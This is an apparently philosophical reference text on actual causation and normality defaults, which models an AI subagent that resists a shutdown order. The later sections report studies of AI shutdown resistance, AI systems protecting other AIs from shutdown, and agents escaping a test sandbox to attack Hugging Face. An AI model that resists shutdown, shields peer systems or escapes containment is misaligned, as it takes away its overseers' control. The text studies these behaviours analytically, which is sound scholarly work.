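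Anne did spill gasoline, so $OG$ is actually 0. But her negligence is no longer a but-for cause, because without the spill Bob would have used his own supply. To find a witness for her negligence, the modeller has to remove the spill while holding $OG$ at 0. In the resulting world, Bob is determined to start a fire but finds no gasoline and gives up, which violates the equation for $OG$. Anne's conduct is more typical in this world than in the actual one, but Bob's is less typical, so the two worlds are incomparable. The witness therefore fails the normality requirement, and Anne's negligence is not a cause. If Bob is merely careless, $OG$ is 0 without the modeller holding it there, and her negligence remains a cause. Bob's fault is a cause in both versions.

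With the new equation, Anne's negligence is a cause in the careless case but not in the malicious one. This matches the courts' verdicts, which the original model could not reproduce. The equation has three weaknesses. It does not cover an opportunist who lights the gasoline only because it happens to be there, although that person's malice would also relieve Anne of responsibility. It relies on the normality requirement, which gave the wrong results for Suzy. And it treats Bob's failure to carry out his plan as abnormal, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock treat it as typical for a backup assassin to do nothing. If the modeller treats Bob's inaction as typical too, Anne's negligence becomes a cause again.

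The proposal leads to a testable prediction. Participants would read two stories in which Bob is equally malicious. In the first, he would have found another way to start the fire, and in the second he would not. If control matters in its own right, participants should rate Anne as less of a cause in the first story. If only abnormality matters, they should rate her the same in both.

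## How a normality ordering can be justified

Experiments can show which acts people treat as abnormal, but they cannot stop a modeller from choosing defaults to suit a verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, admit that a modeller can defeat any claim of actual causation by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness for it. A model with two variables shows how. Let $MD$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a match and $FF$ be 1 if there is a fire, with $FF = MD$, and suppose that both are actually 1. Then:

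- if $(MD=0,\, FF=0) \succ (MD=1,\, FF=1)$, the match is a cause of the fire;
- if $(MD=1,\, FF=1) \succ (MD=0,\, FF=0)$, it is not.

Both modellers use the same equation, so they agree that there would have been no fire without the match. But the second modeller has to say that nothing caused the fire.

The modeller's freedom to choose an ordering is limited because the normality requirement can only remove witnesses. No ordering can make a single event a cause if the definition without normality doesn't already count it as one, though an ordering can make an event part of a joint cause, as happened with Billy's throw. If the modeller drops the requirement and uses normality only for grading, the match remains a cause under any ordering. Grading is easier to manipulate when there are several causes. Anne's negligence and Bob's malice have different witnesses, so a suitable ordering can rank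 either first, tie them or leave them incomparable. A lawyer could therefore use an ordering to shift blame from a client to someone else whose act was also a cause.

### Objective equations and chosen norms

Halpern and Hitchcock defend their approach by separating the equations, which one can in principle check by intervening, from the modeller's choices, such as which variables to include. An engineer might blame a serious traffic accident on the design of the road, an educator on the driver's poor training, a sociologist on the pub near the highway and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock find all four explanations reasonable, and a modeller can represent each by choosing suitable variables.

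Norms add another element of choice. In their later paper, Halpern and Hitchcock expect readers to complain that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that their account of actual causation has all these features, but reply that the place to look for objectivity is the equations, not actual causation. Halpern likewise sees it as an advantage that his definition makes causes relative to a model. People then have to argue about which model better represents the world, as lawyers already do.

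A lawyer who relied on a particular ordering would have to give reasons for it. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest several places to find them:

- **Statute.** If a seat belt breaks in a crash and was weaker than the law requires, it can count as a cause of the passenger's death. If it met the legal standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash.
- **Contract.** Between the parties, keeping to the terms of the contract is the norm.
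- **The reasonable person.** A pedestrian who is crossing legally jumps out of the way of a car and hurts a bystander. The pedestrian is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.
- **Frequency.** Mr Jones usually leaves work at 5:30. If he leaves early one day and dies in an accident on the way home, people tend to imagine him leaving at his usual time.
- **Proper functioning.** There are ways that hearts and spark plugs are supposed to work.

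None of these supports the ordering that cleared the arsonist, so a modeller could write it down but not defend it in court. In harder cases the sources may conflict, and Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect them to always single out one ordering. They cite a study by Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which people's views on abortion affected what they regarded as abnormal care for a fetus, and so what they saw as the cause of a miscarriage. A modeller defending an ordering in such a case would have to argue about abortion itself.

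### Causes as targets for correction

We can already work out from the equations what would happen under any intervention, so it is not obvious why we need a further concept that depends on norms. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Knobe answer that judgements of actual causation pick out good targets for corrective intervention. Their example is a student who has failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All of these may be true, but only the last is worth thinking about. Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people's criteria for naming a cause are worth having because they usually lead to useful interventions. They do not claim that people ask themselves what would be useful when they apply those criteria.

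They give a separate argument for each kind of norm. For statistical norms, they imagine a reviewer who rejects a paper for using "and" more than three times on a page. The paper would have avoided rejection if it had gone to another reviewer, or if its authors had removed nearly every "and". But only changing the reviewer would work as a strategy for other papers, since few reviewers have this objection.

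For moral norms, they return to the professor and the pens. Stopping either the professor or the assistant from taking a pen would have prevented the problem. But stopping the assistant would inconvenience someone who had done nothing wrong to make up for someone who had.

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate norms of proper functioning with a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but the factory runs on the assumption that she is doing something else, so moving her might cause trouble elsewhere. If each does her own job, neither has to check what the other has done or understand how the machine works.

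The argument is most convincing for machines. Even Rosenberg and Glymour, who reject Halpern's theory, accept that when a machine of known design fails, there is a fact about which faulty components caused the failure and which replacements would fix it. With people, the strength of the argument depends on the norm. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a company whose rich and corrupt owners make dolls that most families can't afford. In their view, it might not be morally wrong for an employee to break the company's rules, but the rules still work like norms of proper functioning because they help the company run efficiently. Only someone who wants the company to run efficiently would then have a reason to call the employee a cause.

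These examples also always compare something abnormal with something normal, whereas Anne and malicious Bob are both at fault, so correcting either would make the world more normal. The argument therefore gives no reason to correct Bob's malice first, and it may even favour correcting Anne's negligence. If she had not spilled the gasoline, neither a careless smoker nor a malicious one could have set it alight, but removing Bob's malice would not prevent a careless smoker from doing so. The need for correction can justify treating both negligence and malice as departures from the default, but not ranking malice as the greater departure. For that ranking, Halpern and Hitchcock rely on the law's grading of guilt.

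In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald questions whether the concept of actual causation needs a purpose. People learn about causes partly from cues in a single event, such as two things touching or one thing happening just before another, and the concept may simply have grown out of this learning. If so, the usefulness of norms does not show that causation itself depends on them. This does not refute Hitchcock and Knobe's more modest claim that picking out abnormal factors is useful, whatever the origin of the habit.

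McDonald proposes that causation holds relative to a set of possibilities, and that norms only influence which set people consider. In the pen story, people consider the possibility that the professor obeys the rule while the assistant takes a pen as usual. Relative to that possibility, the professor's act makes a difference to the outcome, so they call it a cause. The assistant's act is also a cause, but relative to a possibility that people tend to ignore. Causation is therefore independent of human norms on this view, which McDonald regards as compatible with Halpern and Hitchcock's formal theory. The modeller's task is not much easier, though, because the choice of one set of possibilities over another still has to be justified.

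### Whether better variables could replace defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer's *Cause without Default* (2017) argues that well-chosen variables make defaults unnecessary. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* quotes a passage in which they point out that a causal model represents a concrete situation, so one can ask whether it does so faithfully. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticises the arguments for adding a normality ordering to structural equations. The unpoisoned coffee case supports this side, because a variable for whether any poison gets neutralised made defaults unnecessary there.

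Badly chosen variables are also easier to detect than bad defaults. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock adapt from Jonathan Bennett, a careless camper will go camping at the start of June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and burn the forest down. If a modeller uses a single variable for the fire, with the value 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June, the equations imply that starting a fire in June would make the camper set off at the start of June, which gets the order of events backwards. Using separate variables for the two months corrects the mistake. A bad default produces no false prediction of this kind, because the normality ordering doesn't affect what the model predicts under any intervention.

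But better variables can't do everything that defaults do. The receptionist's problem would not have arisen if either the professor or the assistant had left the pens alone. The modeller can add variables for the department's rule, the email reminders or the number of pens, but if the model remains accurate, the outcome will still depend on each person's act. Both acts will still be but-for causes, so every version of the definition will count them as causes. The same is true of Anne and Bob.

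An opponent of defaults can accept this and say that the professor and the assistant differ in how people judge them, not in what they caused. Defaults would then belong to a theory of judgement, where they would need just as much justification. A court that has to decide whose act was the proximate cause must still select one, whether that selection counts as part of causation or of judgement.

### One kind of normality or two

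McDonald reports another objection from Blanchard and Schaffer, that several sets of norms can apply to the same event. An act may be common but wrong, or common in one group and rare in another. If we pick the relevant norms according to our interests, what caused what will depend on our interests too. Halpern and Hitchcock can accept this consequence, because they never claimed that actual causation was fully objective. They still need to explain how conflicting norms combine into one ordering.

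Hitchcock and Knobe hold that people combine frequency and goodness into a single overall degree of normality for each possibility. When we call someone abnormal, they argue, we usually mean partly that the person is unusual and partly that something is wrong with them. In *Normality*, Wysocki (2024) ran four experiments to test whether judgments of normality depend on frequency, goodness or both. In the first two, people's judgments varied with how frequent and how good they thought something was, and changing these also changed the judgments. But such averages could also arise if some people judged only by frequency and others only by goodness. In that case, no single ordering would represent everyone.

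Knobe has continued to defend the mixed view. According to the abstract for his lecture announced for January 2026, both statistical and evaluative judgements play a role in how people understand causation (Bauer 2026, *Talk*, Experimental Philosophy Blog).

Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens have reworked Halpern and Hitchcock's theory to treat probability and norms separately. This makes it easier to see whether a verdict depends on what usually happens or on what ought to happen, but it does not settle what to do when the two conflict. Under the most cautious rule, one world would be more normal than another only if it is at least as normal on both scales and more normal on one. But in the pen story the department's rule conflicts with the professors' habit, so the world where Professor Smith takes no pen would be incomparable with the actual one. Smith's act would then fail the normality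 requirement and not count as a cause, although participants readily called Smith the cause.

Another option is to use only descriptive normality. *Counterfactuals*, a chapter that draws on Franz Huber's work, uses a principle called the royal rule to connect descriptive normality with what a person should believe under given conditions. A purely descriptive ordering avoids disputes about values, but it would also excuse any wrong that people commit often enough.

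### Changing the test to fit the case

A well-justified normality ordering does little to prevent manipulation if the modeller can also choose how to use it. Rosenberg and Glymour find four basic tests in Halpern's book and call the changes from one to the next ad hoc. The natural reply is to choose one test in advance and accept its bad results. For example, the normality requirement implies that a gardener's regular watering does not cause her plants to survive. Accepting such results would make the theory less accurate but harder to manipulate.

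Rosenberg and Glymour's strongest example is a murder. An obedient henchman shoots exactly when his gang leader does, and either shot would kill the victim. Let $GS$ be 1 if the leader shoots, $HS$ be 1 if the henchman shoots and $ED$ be 1 if the victim dies, so that

$$HS = GS, \qquad ED = \max(GS,\, HS).$$

All three variables are 1. Under the modified definition, the leader's shot is a cause, because without it neither man would have fired. The henchman's shot is not a cause, because the leader's shot would still have killed the victim. Nor is it part of a cause, because changing the leader's shot is enough to save the victim, so the minimality condition excludes the pair. The normality requirement cannot make the henchman's shot a cause, since it only removes witnesses. Rosenberg and Glymour call the verdict on the henchman morally intolerable and conclude that it would be "a very bad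 thing" for the theory to guide the law.

The 2005 definition gives a better answer. It lets the modeller set $GS$ to 0 as a side variable, and the victim's death then depends on the henchman's shot. Clause (b) holds because that shot kills the victim whatever the leader does. Both men have the same witness, a world where nobody shoots. That world obeys the equations and is more normal than the actual one, so both shots are causes and rank equally. The example is therefore an objection to the modified definition, not to normality orderings. But Rosenberg and Glymour's warning about the law still deserves attention, because a judge with a verdict already in mind could choose the definition, the test and the ordering to reach it.

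### A norm against causing harm

A norm such as "do not cause harm" makes the choice of defaults circular. Suppose two tenants each plug in a heater, and together the heaters overload the wiring and damage the building, though either alone would have been safe. Let $A$ be 1 if the first tenant uses a heater, let $B$ be 1 if the second does, and let $D = \min(A, B)$ be 1 if there is damage. Suppose also that using a heater is the default unless it breaks the norm.

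If the first tenant caused the damage, she broke the norm, so the default for $A$ is 0. The world without her heater is then more normal than the actual one, and her using it counts as a cause. If she did not cause the damage, she broke no norm, so the default for $A$ is 1. The world without her heater is then less normal, and her using it does not count as a cause. Each answer follows from assuming it, so the norm gives no reason to prefer either.

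This matters in practice because many serious prohibitions forbid causing something, as a rule against killing forbids causing a death. The modeller can avoid the circularity by using norms about conduct and states of mind that apply whether or not any harm follows. Halpern and Hitchcock's scale of guilt meets this condition, even though it mentions causes. They define a reckless person as one who knows what harm her actions *might* cause. What her actions might cause depends on what would happen in various circumstances, which the equations describe, and not on which act caused this particular harm. Similarly, we can decide that Anne was negligent before any fire starts, and even if none ever does.

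### The neighbour known to be unreliable

Livengood's example of an unreliable neighbour is a useful test of how to handle conflicting norms. The neighbour promised to water the flowers, but everyone knows that she usually forgets. Halpern and Hitchcock ask in a footnote whether people could escape moral responsibility by building a reputation for negligence if such unreliability made them less of a cause.

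The answer depends partly on which frequency matters. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two Types of Typicality*, distinguish what is typical for a particular person from what is typical in a population. This neighbour usually forgets, but most people who agree to water someone's flowers presumably do it. The earlier model, $FD = \min(H,\, 1-NW)$, still applies. The weather is hot, the neighbour does not water the flowers and they die. With cool weather as the default, the table shows whether her omission meets the normality requirement, and how it compares with the heat if the modeller uses grading alone.

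| What sets the default for watering | Does her omission meet the requirement? | Her omission compared with the heat |
|---|---|---|
| Her promise | Yes | Incomparable |
| What people who promise usually do | Yes | Incomparable |
| What she usually does | No | A worse cause |
| Her promise and her own habit, with no priority between them | No | Incomparable |

The last row is the most troubling. A modeller who cannot decide between her promise and her habit must leave the watered world incomparable with the actual one, and an incomparable witness fails the requirement. She is therefore cleared even if her reputation doesn't outweigh her promise, provided it leaves the modeller undecided. Under grading alone, she would still count as a cause in that case.

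There are good reasons to base the normality ordering on the promise. Otherwise the neighbour could improve her position by breaking more promises. The pen experiment also suggests that a bad habit does not excuse much, since participants blamed the professor although professors regularly took pens. But that experiment concerned a group's habit, and the neighbour's habit is her own. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose propose that causal judgements about people are closely tied to responsibility, so what is typical of a group should affect those judgements differently from what is typical of the individual. If they are right about responsibility, there is little reason to expect a record of broken promises to excuse her.

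Corrective intervention does not settle whether it is normal for an unreliable neighbour to break her promise to water the plants. The moral reason for correction favours making her keep her promise, but the statistical reason favours asking somebody else next time, since that is more likely to work. *Absence and Abnormality* contrasts a person who fails to water their own plants, which is abnormal, with Jeff Bezos, whose failure to water them is normal. The neighbour falls between the two, because her failure is wrong but expected.

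To represent Halpern and Hitchcock's guess that some of the causal responsibility would pass to the homeowner, the model needs a variable for the choice of neighbour. Let $UN$ be 1 if the homeowner asks the unreliable neighbour and 0 if he asks one who is certain to water the flowers, so that

$$FD = \min(H,\, UN,\, 1-NW).$$

Suppose her promise makes watering the default if the homeowner asks her, and doing nothing is normal for her if he asks someone else. The witness for his choice is then a world where he asks the reliable neighbour and only the heat is abnormal. The witness for her omission is a world where she waters the flowers, but it still contains both the heat and his unwise choice. His choice is therefore the better cause. Her omission is still a cause, and it is just as much a breach of her promise as before.

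Suppose instead that the neighbour had a good reputation, so that asking her was as sensible as asking anyone else. Neither witness would contain an unwise choice, and the two causes would tie. So her bad reputation lowers her from joint first place to second, as Halpern and Hitchcock guessed. But the tie is hard to accept, because it makes a homeowner who chose sensibly as much a cause of the flowers' death as a neighbour who broke her promise.

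## A subagent that resists shutdown: choosing the defaults

An AI system can be in the same position as the homeowner who relied on an unreliable neighbour. Suppose one AI system, the principal AI, launches another, the subagent, to do part of a task. Someone then orders the subagent to stop. The subagent resists, the principal AI does nothing about it, and the work goes on. The launch made this outcome possible, and the resistance came between the two, so the resistance is an intervening act like Bob's.

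Halpern and Hitchcock's examples are about people, weather and machines, not AI systems. The causal model below and the calculations made with it are this reference's own.

### Three root variables

The stop order is part of the context, so it cannot itself be a cause. The variables are:

- $L$ is 1 if the principal launches the subagent;
- $D$ is 1 if the subagent is disposed to resist a stop order;
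- $G$ is 1 if the principal stops the subagent;
- $R$ is 1 if the subagent resists;
- $H$ is 1 if the work continues after the order.

The root variables are $L$, $D$ and $G$. The other two have these equations:

$$R = \min(L,\, D), \qquad H = \min(L,\, R,\, 1 - G).$$

In the actual world $L = 1$, $D = 1$ and $G = 0$, so the subagent resists and the work continues. Changing any one of the three root values would have prevented this:

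| World | $L$ | $D$ | $G$ | $R$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for the launch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Witness for the disposition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Witness for the failure to stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The launch, the disposition and the principal's failure to stop the subagent are therefore all but-for causes. The 2005 definition also lets the modeller change side variables, but that produces no better witnesses here. For example, clause (b) rules out a world with no launch and an obedient subagent as a witness for the launch, just as it ruled out a blameless Bob in the witness for Anne's negligence. The launch has one other witness, in which resistance occurs without a subagent, but that world violates the equation for $R$ and is less normal than the one in the table.

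### Eight ways to assign the defaults

A default of 1 for $L$ means that launching such a subagent is typical. A default of 1 for $D$ means that such subagents typically resist stop orders, and for $G$ it means that principals typically stop a subagent that resists. Each of the three variables has two possible defaults, so there are eight combinations of defaults. The table shows which root values meet the normality requirement in each.

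| Default for $L$ | Default for $D$ | Default for $G$ | Causes of the continued work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Launch, disposition, failure to stop |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Launch, disposition |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Launch, failure to stop |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Launch |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Disposition, failure to stop |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Disposition |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Failure to stop |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Each root value is a cause in exactly the four settings where it is atypical, because its witness changes only that root variable and what follows from it. In the last setting everything is typical, so none of the three root values counts as a cause, although changing any of them would have stopped the work.

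A modeller may also regard launching and not launching as equally typical. The launch then still counts as a cause, as the assistant's taking a pen did.

If launching subagents is routine, the launch no longer counts as a cause, whatever the subagent is like. In two of those four settings, the subagent's disposition is atypical, and the doctrine of intervening acts might lead one to expect this result. In the other two, such a subagent would be expected to resist, and the launch still doesn't count as a cause. The launch is excluded because it is ordinary, whether or not the subagent acted freely. The causal model is the same for a subagent that considers the order and rejects it as for one that ignores every order because of a software fault.

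But if launching is atypical, the launch remains a cause, however deliberate or outrageous the subagent's resistance. In this causal model, the requirement cannot exclude an earlier act because of a later one, just as it could not exclude Anne's negligence because of Bob's malice.

Grading does compare the launch and the disposition. When both are atypical, the witness for each still contains the other, so the better cause is whichever the modeller considers the worse departure from the norm, and the ranking adds nothing to that judgement.

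For Anne and Bob, that opinion came from the law's scale of guilty minds. The scale is harder to apply to a subagent, because someone would have to decide whether it meant to defy the order, misunderstood it or was still following an earlier instruction to finish the task. Defiance would be near the top of the scale, but an honest misunderstanding might involve no fault.

If the modeller drops the requirement and only grades causes, a routine launch is still a cause but ranks below an atypical disposition. In the last setting, where nothing was a cause under the requirement, all three root values become causes. Their witnesses are incomparable unless the modeller judges which departure from the defaults would be strangest.

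The act of resistance, $R = 1$, is also a candidate. Under the 2005 definition, it ties with the disposition if the disposition is atypical, as Bob's throw tied with his malice. If the disposition is typical, neither meets the requirement.

### Rules about accepting shutdown

The defaults could come from rules that AI developers publish. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft of the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) describes the code's aim as keeping these systems firmly under human control and preventing them from acting on their own. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires AI systems to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

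Such a rule supports a default of 0 for $D$. Because it concerns conduct, it also avoids the circularity of a norm against causing harm. But it is weaker evidence of a norm than the pen rule in the philosophy department. Microsoft published it as a draft that it had not yet used in training, and the rule covers only Microsoft's own systems. A modeller who applied it to another company's subagent would need a further reason, such as the authority of the person who gave the stop order.

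A rule about accepting shutdown does not determine the default for $L$, because a principal can launch subagents and still shut down when told to. If nothing forbids launching them and doing so is common, the default for $L$ is 1. The rule does not directly determine the default for $G$ either, since a principal that ignores a subagent's resistance has not itself refused to shut down. But THE Journal also reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A principal that followed that ranking would stop the subagent, so on this reading the default for $G$ is 1. The disposition and the failure to stop the subagent are then causes of the continued work, but the launch is not.

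### Measured rates of resistance

Choosing defaults by frequency can lead to a different answer. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading AI systems a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each system that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown, and they counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. In another version, they also told the systems to comply with shutdown requests. The table gives the rates for the three systems Thorstad calls the most capable, and the default for $D$ that each rate would imply if the default were whatever happened in most runs.

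| AI system | Not told to comply | Default for $D$ | Told to comply | Default for $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 88–95% | 1 | 2% | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 88–95% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 88–95% | 1 | 72% | 1 |

One added instruction therefore reverses the default for two of the three systems. The subagent in the causal model has received a stop order, so the rates for systems told to comply are the better guide. Grok 4's resistance rate was still 67% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

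Thorstad does not find the high rates in the first version surprising. The systems had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. They were not clearly breaking a rule, which matters for the defaults. GPT-5 and o3 often resisted when it was unclear what they ought to do, but rarely did once the researchers had told them. Their statistical and prescriptive defaults therefore agree when the order is clear. Only Grok 4 still resisted in most runs after being plainly told not to.

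He gives four reasons for caution about using the experiment to predict catastrophes. The task involved no significant harm, it was one study of one task, most of the remaining resistance came from a single system, and clearer instructions removed the behaviour. Three leading systems stopped resisting altogether when a team at Google DeepMind told them how to shut down. They also stopped when told the reason, which was that a more capable system was going to replace them.

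The first three reasons also apply to setting a default. A rate measured on mathematics problems may not hold for a subagent managing a company's files, and one AI system's rate cannot be used to predict another's. The fourth reason suggests that the wording of the order may matter as much as the subagent's disposition. The causal model cannot represent this, because the order is part of the context.

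Some philosophers argue that we should expect resistance even without measurements. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if one continues to exist, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to avoid being shut down. Elliott Thornley has proved a more precise version. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If subagents were like this, their nature would make 1 the default for $D$.

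Thorstad replies that the informal argument covers only one goal at a time, whereas a system may also have the goal of respecting what people want. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has interfered with the button. An agent trained not to interfere could violate that assumption. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found in the street but drops it when asked. The measured rates suggest that o3 and GPT-5 behaved more like the dog, at least in that experiment, so the theoretical argument is not enough to set the default for a particular subagent.

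### AI systems that protect one another

A principal that fails to stop its subagent may be unable to, or may be protecting the subagent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight AI systems tested acted to protect another AI system, at rates of up to 99%. The researchers had not told them to do this, and had only informed them of past interactions with the other system. The behaviour was stronger when the other system had been cooperative, but it also occurred when the protecting system recognised the other as uncooperative.

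Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes scenarios set in a fictional company. One AI system had to evaluate another system's performance or manage the files that contained that system, and doing the job faithfully would have led to the other's shutdown. A principal deciding whether to stop its subagent is in a similar position. If principals usually protect their subagents, the statistical default for $G$ is 0, and the failure to stop is no longer a cause.

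However, the 99% is a maximum, and a default should be based on the usual rate in the circumstances of the case. The systems in the study also had not launched the systems they protected. A principal might be more protective of a subagent that is doing the principal's work, or it might treat the subagent as a disposable tool.

The study also found that AI systems resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another AI system was present. A subagent works for a principal and so is never entirely alone. Experiments on a single system may therefore underestimate how often a subagent would resist shutdown.

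If launching subagents is routine, resistance is common and principals usually ignore it, defaults based only on frequency give the last row of the table, where nothing is a cause. With the prescriptive defaults for the same events, both the disposition and the failure to stop were causes.

### How frequent resistance shifts the cause to the launch

Suppose first that the launch is atypical, perhaps because the principal had no permission to delegate. If resistance is atypical too, the launch and the disposition are both causes. If resistance becomes common and the modeller treats whatever is common as normal, only the launch is still a cause. It is now a better cause, even though the launch itself has not changed, because the subagent's disposition to resist is still part of its witness but is no longer abnormal.

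A routine launch cannot gain in this way, because the requirement excludes it whatever the subagent does. But if subagents are known to resist often, it may be negligent to launch one that probably won't stop when told to, even if launching a subagent is otherwise normal. In that case, the same evidence changes the default for $D$ from 0 to 1 and the default for $L$ from 1 to 0. If principals do not typically intervene, this change makes the launch the only cause instead of the disposition.

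This resembles the case of the homeowner who chose an unreliable neighbour, but here the verdict changes completely. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a suggestion by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that gives some support for such a change. She argues that judgements of causation pick out relationships that also hold in other situations. Launching a subagent hardly ever leads to this kind of trouble if subagents rarely resist, but it usually does if they usually resist, and then "the launch caused it" is useful to know for future launches.

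The change need not be sudden. Icard and colleagues' measure of causal strength, which depends on how readily people imagine each event, changes gradually. Suppose that people take the principal's failure to stop the subagent for granted and imagine the launch with probability 0.8, an invented number for something fairly routine. If they imagine resistance about as often as it occurs, rates of 2%, 72% and 95% from the experiment give these strengths:

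| Probability of imagining the disposition to resist | Strength of the launch | Strength of the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The launch becomes a stronger cause than the disposition once resistance is easier to imagine than the launch. On this measure, even a routine launch is a strong cause if the subagent is very likely to resist, whereas the normality requirement excludes a routine launch however likely resistance is. If ordinary people judge such cases as the formula predicts, that is another reason to prefer grading to the requirement. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction on cases involving AI systems, and people who don't know the rates could not be expected to base their judgments on them.

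When a rule and a rate conflict, the modeller must decide which takes priority. If a system like Grok 4 resists shutdown 72% of the time, resistance is typical by that rate but atypical under a rule that it should accept shutdown. A modeller who gives neither priority must treat the obedient subagent's world as incomparable in normality with the actual one. The disposition to resist then fails the requirement, as the unreliable neighbour's omission did.

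We could avoid this problem by using the rate to set the default for the disposition and the rule to set the default for the act. A rule about accepting shutdown forbids resisting, so $R$ could have a default of 0 even when the subagent is disposed to resist. This is an exception to the assumption that variables typically obey their equations, like the exception for the backup assassin. The witness for $R = 1$ can now be a world where the subagent is disposed to resist but does not. That world is more normal than the actual one, so the resistance is a cause even if the disposition behind it is typical. The eight verdicts on the root values do not change.

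This gives a sensible result in the last row of the table, where the forbidden act becomes the only cause. But if the launch is atypical (launching the subagent was not acceptable) and the disposition typical (its resistance was to be expected), the act still ranks second to the launch, even with a rule against resisting. Removing the launch also removes the forbidden resistance, while removing only the resistance leaves the improper launch in place.

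### Taking an earlier state as the default

A modeller who distrusts both rules and rates can instead make the state at some starting time the default, as Halpern and Hitchcock did for the oxygen in the laboratory chamber. This is how they would represent Michael Moore's view that causes are events, meaning changes in the state of something, and not standing conditions.

Suppose the starting time is just before the launch. No subagent is running, nobody is resisting and the principal has not stopped anything, so $L$, $R$ and $G$ all default to 0. But the developer has already trained the AI system that will become the subagent, and it is already disposed to resist, so $D$ defaults to 1. The launch is then the best cause, and the act of resistance is second.

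If the starting time is instead just before the stop order, the subagent is already running, so the default for $L$ is 1. The disposition and the principal's inaction are still defaults. Only the resistance is a change, so it is the only cause.

These defaults need no moral judgement or statistics, but the starting time determines the verdict. Someone investigating why the principal delegates so freely would naturally start before the launch, and someone investigating why the order failed would start with the order. Neither choice is arbitrary, but by deciding what to investigate, each investigator has largely settled which act to blame.

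### A dispute about what was to be expected

In a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the parties similarly disagree about how far OpenAI should have expected its AI agents to misbehave. In July, about 700 of the agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack did not involve shutdown resistance.

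OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, and that it told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced AI models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

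If the company takes the principal AI's place in the table, the state treats the agents' misbehaviour as expected, and the launch without safeguards and the failure to stop the agents as departures from what a developer should do. That makes the launch and the failure to stop them the causes. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs run similar tests with similar safeguards, OpenAI's conduct was at least statistically normal. But the reply also helps the state, because a problem that every major lab has identified is one OpenAI could have foreseen.

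The court may never have to choose a single cause, since the state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance. Even if it did, the 80 incidents would not show that misbehaviour was typical enough to be the default, because that depends on whether they occurred in a hundred tests or a million.

An event can be foreseeable without being typical. Suppose that each subagent has a 2% chance of resisting a clear order, as o3 did, and that the chances are independent. With 35 subagents, at least one is more likely than not to resist, and with 100 the probability is about 87%. (These figures are too high if copies of the same AI system behave alike, as they may well do.) Each subagent's default is still to comply, so under the requirement the resisting subagent's disposition is a cause and a routine launch is not. A court that asked what a person launching 100 subagents should have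 foreseen could reasonably hold that person liable.

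## The same subagent with different variables, equations and definitions

Defaults are only one of the modeller's choices. Suppose everyone agrees on what happened: the principal AI launched the subagent, the subagent was disposed to resist and did resist, the principal did not stop it, and the work went on. Two modellers who also agree on the defaults can still reach different verdicts if they use different definitions of cause, different equations or different variables. The equations so far have been

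$$R = \min(L,\, D), \qquad H = \min(L,\, R,\, 1 - G),$$

and the recalculations below are again this reference's own.

### The act of resisting

The launch, the disposition and the failure to stop the subagent are root variables, and each counts as a cause in the four settings where it is atypical. The act of resisting, $R = 1$, depends on other variables, so its status as a cause is less stable.

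Under the 2005 definition, the modeller sets $R$ to 0, which ends the work, and may also change side variables. But clause (b) rules out changing $L$ or $G$, because the work stops if there is no subagent or if the principal stops it. The modeller can change $D$, which affects the work only through $R$. The act therefore has two possible witnesses:

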